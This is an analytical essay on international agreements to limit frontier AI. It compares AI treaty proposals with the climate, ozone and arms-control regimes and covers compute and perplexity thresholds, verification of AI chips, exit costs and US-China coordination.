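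Unlike a compute threshold, a perplexity limit would account for better algorithms, at least those that improve prediction. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response, but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code. This is a large omission. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same prediction score but capability scores of 127 and 149. A limit on prediction alone would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning.

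Companies could also manipulate the perplexity figure. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that a company could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text badly and so appear weaker than it was. They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing and could form part of a larger scheme, partly because it is harder to manipulate than a company's written argument that its model is safe.

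All of these proposals would leave out Chinese developers if the rules applied only in the United States. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would require slowing progress for many years, much longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause first, to gain time and show that it is serious, and then negotiate an international agreement. If China refused, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing the lead. Amodei also supports coordination with China but wants to keep restrictions on chip exports in the meantime. The two governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which will require them at least to agree on what counts as an incident.

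## How far does the comparison with climate hold?

Writers who compare AI with climate change draw opposite lessons from the same negotiations. *To Address AI Risks, Draw Lessons From Climate Change* describes "astounding progress", made step by step, to the point where solar power is cheaper than coal. Perlo (2025), in *After Paris*, counts 21 years of conferences before governments signed "a meager pact", and warns that governments will not have that much time with AI.

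Vague wording helped the climate convention by keeping the United States in while governments learned more and argued over costs. It also let governments put off cutting emissions. Whether the same trade-off suits AI depends on how similar the two problems are.

| Feature | Climate change | Frontier AI | How useful is a vague agreement for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that matter | Many large emitters | Mainly the United States and China | Less, because few signatures count for much |
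| Speed | Decades | Months or years | Less, because delay costs more |
| Agreement on the science | Very strong on the cause by 2001 | Experts disagree about how serious the danger is | More, because talks can begin before experts agree |
| Unit of measurement | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | Training compute, a rough substitute for danger | More, until researchers find a better measure |
| Checking | Fuel records, satellites and air samples | Data centres are visible, but software mostly is not | Less, because rivals may expect cheating |
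| Military value | Mostly indirect | High | Less, because each side wants proof |
| Companies | Mostly follow rules that governments set | Hold the models and the evidence, and make their own promises | Less, because duties on states may not reach them |

### Two states with most of the capacity

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that AI is harder to govern than the climate partly because it involves "more diverse actors". Perlo argues almost the reverse, that a few countries control the most advanced computing and that India, Russia and Brazil are unlikely ever to matter as much to AI as they do to emissions. Both can be right, because rules for everyone who uses AI would have to reach companies and individuals in every country, while rules for training the most capable models could start with two governments.

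Giving the ten equal states in the earlier example unequal capacities shows how this concentration affects a treaty. Suppose two states each hold 40 per cent of the world's AI capacity and the other eight each hold 2.5 per cent. One large state will accept a burden of up to 2, and the other up to 3. One small state will accept only 1, and the remaining seven will accept up to 4, 5 and so on to 10. A state still joins if the treaty's burden is no more than it will accept, but its effort now counts in proportion to its capacity.

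| Duty on each member | States that join | Their share of capacity | Weighted effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 9 | 97.5% | 1.95 |
| 3 | 8 | 57.5% | 1.73 |
| 4 | 7 | 17.5% | 0.70 |
| 5 | 6 | 15% | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.25 |

The ten states accept the same burdens as before, from 1 to 10, but the best duty falls from 5 or 6 to 2 because the two states with most of the capacity are among the least willing. The number of signatures hardly reflects this. Raising the duty from 1 to 2 or from 3 to 4 loses one state in each case, but the first change nearly doubles the effort and the second cuts it by more than half. A treaty with a duty of 4 would still look respectable, with seven of the ten states as members.

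The Call for Control has a similar weakness, since neither the United States nor China is among its 21 countries. Harvard International Review's *Envisioning an AI Paris Agreement* warns that the biggest contributors to the risk may also stay out of the Council of Europe's AI treaty, as the United States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol.

The example assumes that each state decides independently, which is unrealistic for rivals. If the more willing large state would join only alongside the other, a duty of 3 would keep both out, and the effort would fall from 1.73 to 0.53. If only the two large states signed a treaty, with separate duties set at the most each was willing to bear, their combined effort would be 2.0 (0.4 × 2 + 0.4 × 3), slightly more than the best uniform treaty achieves with nine members.

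The real shares could be even more unequal. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) includes a scenario in which the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips. China threatens war over American AI development, and the two countries then make an agreement under which China mostly checks that the United States is moving slowly. The 80 per cent figure is an assumption, but the scenario shows how a two-state agreement could place nearly all its duties on one side, which would probably want something in return.

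### Little time and little agreement

Protocols have often entered into force long after their framework conventions. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) gives the intervals.

| Convention | Later treaty | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| Climate | Kyoto Protocol | 11 years |
| Climate | Paris Agreement | 22 years |
| Biodiversity | Cartagena Protocol, on genetically modified organisms | 10 years |
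| Biodiversity | Nagoya Protocol, on genetic resources | 21 years |
| Vienna Convention on ozone | Montreal Protocol | 4 months |

The ozone case shows that a framework need not be slow, but that case had unusual advantages, including companies that expected to sell the replacement chemicals. An eleven-year interval like Kyoto's would be far too long for AI. Some researchers want regulators to revise compute thresholds as often as every couple of months, which would mean about 66 revisions in that time. *Notes from the other existential risk*, written by a climate professional, makes the general point that AI may leave fewer years for learning from mistakes.

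Scientific disagreement is a better reason to leave some things open. The AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio considers AI a potential threat to human existence, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, called such claims "complete B.S." Perlo replies that governments did not wait for certainty about the climate. They judged their commitments inadequate in 1995, years before the scientific consensus became very strong.

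This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to postpone talks until experts agree, but it is less helpful for writing the treaty. Governments in 1995 could already measure emissions, so they could negotiate cuts while scientists were still working out the effects. AI researchers disagree about both how likely a catastrophe is and what they should measure to anticipate one.

Villalobos and Maas connect this to the *Collingridge dilemma*, the problem that a technology is easiest to control early, when people know least about its effects. They worry that a rushed, detailed treaty could lock in the wrong rules for decades, because treaties with many members are hard to amend. Knowing so little is therefore a reason to leave room for change, but AI is moving so fast that it is dangerous to leave the important duties undecided for long.

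### What can rivals check?

Climate negotiators could measure emissions in tonnes even when they disagreed about how much each country should emit. AI has no equally good unit. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) reviewed proposals for international rules and found suggested compute thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. Governments could therefore agree on the principle of a threshold and still have very different treaties in mind.

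Verifying what other countries are doing is also harder for AI than for climate. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes that software, which spreads and changes quickly, is harder to monitor than physical nuclear material. Most proposals start with AI chips because they are physical and only a few companies make them. Scholefield and colleagues consider customs and financial records the most feasible way to track chips, followed by satellite images and other remote ways of spotting data centres, then inspections. They rank monitoring devices inside the chips last because these need more research and might require replacing or altering chips already in use.

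AI's military value makes reliable checks more important. Harvard International Review points out that the United States and China may be less willing to restrain themselves over AI than over emissions, partly because many Americans fear giving Chinese companies an advantage. GCSP's *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe* argues, by contrast, that hostile states have cooperated before on ozone, disease, the climate and nuclear proliferation, and that a shared sense of threat may be enough to get the two countries to negotiate.

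That may well be enough to start talks. But most of those examples did not require a government to give up a possible weapon, and the exceptions suggest that general promises are risky. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspections. *Governing Dual-Use Technologies* (Wasil and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Soviet Union secretly developed biological weapons after joining the convention, and that the outside world learned of this from defectors. By contrast, the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), under which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their nuclear forces, had detailed technical requirements and elaborate checks.

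Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers START perhaps the closest precedent for a limit on AI. He also describes a less encouraging one, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which set exact limits on the size and guns of warships that navies had not yet built. Several parties broke it, some only in spirit, and Japan eventually gave notice to end it. Exact limits can help rivals detect cheating, but they cannot make rivals want the agreement.

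A treaty on AI would also have to reach companies, since they train the models and run most of the tests, but international law mainly addresses governments. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, for example, offers companies only "ethical guidance", as Golpayegani and colleagues note. According to Villalobos and Maas, the Council of Europe's treaty has exceptions for private companies, national security, defence and work done before a system's release. Together, these exceptions could leave out much of frontier AI development. The United States and the European Commission, whose roles GPPi's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026) examines, dominated the talks on that treaty, so China's absence from it is unsurprising.

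### Starting early and making it costly to leave

Perlo wanted governments to start work on an AI agreement at the summit after Paris, so that later negotiations could settle the practical details. Even a draft would help, because governments could use it once the risks became concrete. That summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, and its declaration does not mention risk.

Perlo asked for serious discussion of "binding, enforceable agreements" rather than more declarations, and criticised Kyoto's negotiators for misjudging what American politicians would accept. An early summit text on AI would give governments nothing to build on if it lacked the climate convention's fixed meetings and compulsory reports.

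Governments may not act early. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) argues that major change in global institutions requires a crisis, although it acknowledges that the Montreal Protocol came quickly. It identifies the lack of red lines, especially against AI that nobody could control or contain, as the main gap. If major change does require a crisis, Perlo's draft becomes more valuable, because a crisis leaves little time for writing a treaty. The break-ins of summer 2026 prompted the Call for Control in September, but there were no agreed thresholds to put into it.

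Josephine Schwab, who leads an AI governance research team, argued in *What AI governance can learn from climate* that people working on AI safety had largely ignored the climate experience. A reader who works on climate found the parallels convincing but not very useful, since they mostly showed how hard it is to act wisely on such problems. Schwab replied that governments should make specific capability tests a legal condition for releasing a model, include disincentives to leaving in any treaty, and work through existing political networks. She conceded that setting the tests had been difficult because the technology changes so fast.

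Her suggestion about exit costs responds directly to the climate record. She thinks the Paris Agreement failed partly because a country could leave at no cost, and she contrasts it with the Montreal Protocol, which limited trade with non-members. But a government may refuse to join a treaty it cannot easily leave, so Finke wants to allow withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The two ideas are compatible because a state could be free to leave but lose access to the other members' markets.

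Such a penalty would probably work better on smaller states than on the United States and China, the two that matter most. If either left, the remaining members would have much less to withhold, and cutting off trade would hurt them too. Montreal did not face this difficulty because the main producers of the chemicals joined early.

### Which details should come first?

Several proposals for an AI treaty try to avoid repeating the climate talks. Villalobos and Maas want a framework convention with some detailed duties from the start. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework followed quickly by a protocol on safety. Scholefield and colleagues favour a *conditional treaty*, whose duties begin when a model's training passes a compute threshold. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*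 (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would begin with limits on AI development. Finke builds on that proposal by working out how the limits should end.

| Proposal | What it fixes first | What it postpones |
|---|---|---|
| Villalobos and Maas | Bans that states already support, basic checking, and a list of protocols, perhaps with deadlines | Rules on disputed or uncertain matters |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | An objective, principles and regular meetings, then a protocol with four levels of risk | Where each level begins, and much of the monitoring and enforcement |
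| Scholefield and colleagues | Audits above a threshold, and a duty to pause a model if the risk is unacceptable | The threshold itself, and how much risk is unacceptable |
| Scher and colleagues | Limits on training and research, with checks on chips | The decision that development can safely resume |
| Finke | A compute limit, a five-year term and a right to withdraw | The conditions for raising the limit |

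Villalobos and Maas fear that governments will split into two camps without a shared framework. The United States and its allies might write a treaty on model safety that protects their lead, while China and developing countries write another that emphasises sharing the benefits of AI. A framework could contain general promises on both subjects and leave the specifics to later protocols. Climate and biodiversity negotiators made similar bargains at Rio.

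The best argument against the two authors' proposal is one they cite themselves, the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück's argument that states that need a framework convention are probably already deadlocked, so the protocols will be slow and difficult too. In response, the two authors propose a hybrid like the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which set detailed rules for transporting waste across borders but left liability for a later protocol.

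A hybrid works only if states agree on something specific. Villalobos and Maas point to UN resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI and to growing support for banning some systems, such as those that might be misaligned or could easily be misused. But the resolutions are general and non-binding, and a ban on systems that might be misaligned could cover almost any advanced model. Governments would still have to decide how much evidence of misalignment should trigger the ban, the kind of question the Seoul ministers left unanswered. A deadline for protocols could help, although governments can ignore one, as they did with the second climate review.

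Cass-Beggs and colleagues put less detail into their convention. Its objective, "beneficial, safe and inclusive" AI for all humanity, is at least as open-ended as the climate convention's. They put the detail in a safety protocol, which a core group of states could adopt before everyone else.

| Level of risk to global safety | What the protocol would require |
|---|---|
| Negligible | No common rules |
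| Manageable | A licence that meets international standards |
| Tolerable | Development only in a joint international laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development until better safeguards exist |

The difficulty is assigning a model to one of these levels. Cass-Beggs and colleagues mention nuclear power as a guide, where the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core typically has to be below one in 10,000 a year. An article in TIME supporting the conditional treaty also borrows from nuclear safety but suggests a limit of one in 50,000 a year for the risk of losing control of a model. The fivefold difference is a smaller problem than measurement, because nobody can yet measure an AI model's risk nearly that precisely. Engineers can estimate a reactor's risk partly from how often its pumps and valves fail, but AI developers have no comparable records for loss of control.

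If scientists disagree about a model, Cass-Beggs and colleagues would base the decision on the most cautious estimate in a reasonable range. This rule gives developers a reason to improve the science, because better evidence could move their model to a less restricted level. It also gives a lot of power to whoever decides which estimates are reasonable.

Scholefield and colleagues would leave such judgements to the national AI safety institutes, which could revise the compute threshold as methods improved. Governments would not have to renegotiate the treaty each time, just as the Montreal Protocol's members can tighten its limits without a new treaty. But governments would hand over the question they find hardest to agree on, and before signing, many would want to know roughly where the threshold would be.

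A conditional treaty may attract states because its restrictions take effect later. The TIME article, published shortly before President Trump's second term, said the treaty would not affect any existing AI. A government may accept a rule more readily before it knows whether its own companies will be the first to reach the limit. Cass-Beggs and colleagues similarly argue that countries are more likely to promise to share the profits from AI before anyone has earned them. The risk is that a state signs readily and then leaves once the rule applies to it, as Canada left the Kyoto Protocol shortly before its obligations came due.

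Scher and colleagues of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement that would demand more of its members from the start. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and bans research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the members would not trust one another, inspectors would track AI chips and check how people use them. This is the opposite of Rio's approach, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

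Finke looked at comparable treaties on weapons and the environment to see how limits on AI would end, and found that none specifies exactly what would have to happen for the whole treaty to lapse. States joining an AI treaty would care about this more than usual, because they would be giving up large economic gains and would want to know when they could have them.

Finke proposes reversing the order of the ozone agreements, which began with research under the Vienna Convention and left restrictions for later. He argues that AI moves so much faster that the restrictions should come first and the conditions for relaxing them later. A new organisation would have five years to propose those conditions, which would have to address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The four-month notice period for withdrawal is based on the fastest construction of a frontier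 data centre so far, so that members would have time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the treaty started building one.

The plan has a weak point at the end of the fifth year. If the members cannot agree on the conditions by then, they must either agree to extend the treaty by two years or let it end. Members who want to extend it therefore need the others' consent, so a government that wants to resume development has little reason to compromise. Finke also accepts that better algorithms and data would keep improving AI under a compute limit.

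Other authors doubt that states will agree on any single treaty soon. In an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick expect a "regime complex", meaning many overlapping institutions with different members and tasks. Scholefield and colleagues report that Klein and Patrick think non-binding agreements and shared norms could prepare the way for treaties. According to Harvard International Review, most experts who compare AI with climate change prefer a scientific body like the IPCC to a treaty. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) likewise identifies scientific support and regular updating as the main lessons of the climate agreements.

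NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* describes a modest first institution that might collect evidence, support common standards for testing and incident reporting, and help governments that lack expertise, without licensing every model. It could build on the existing network of AI institutes and begin without a universal treaty. Like the climate convention, this plan sets procedures first and postpones limits. It would not slow any developer down, but it could produce the shared measurements that the stricter treaties need, provided that American and Chinese developers gave it their test results.
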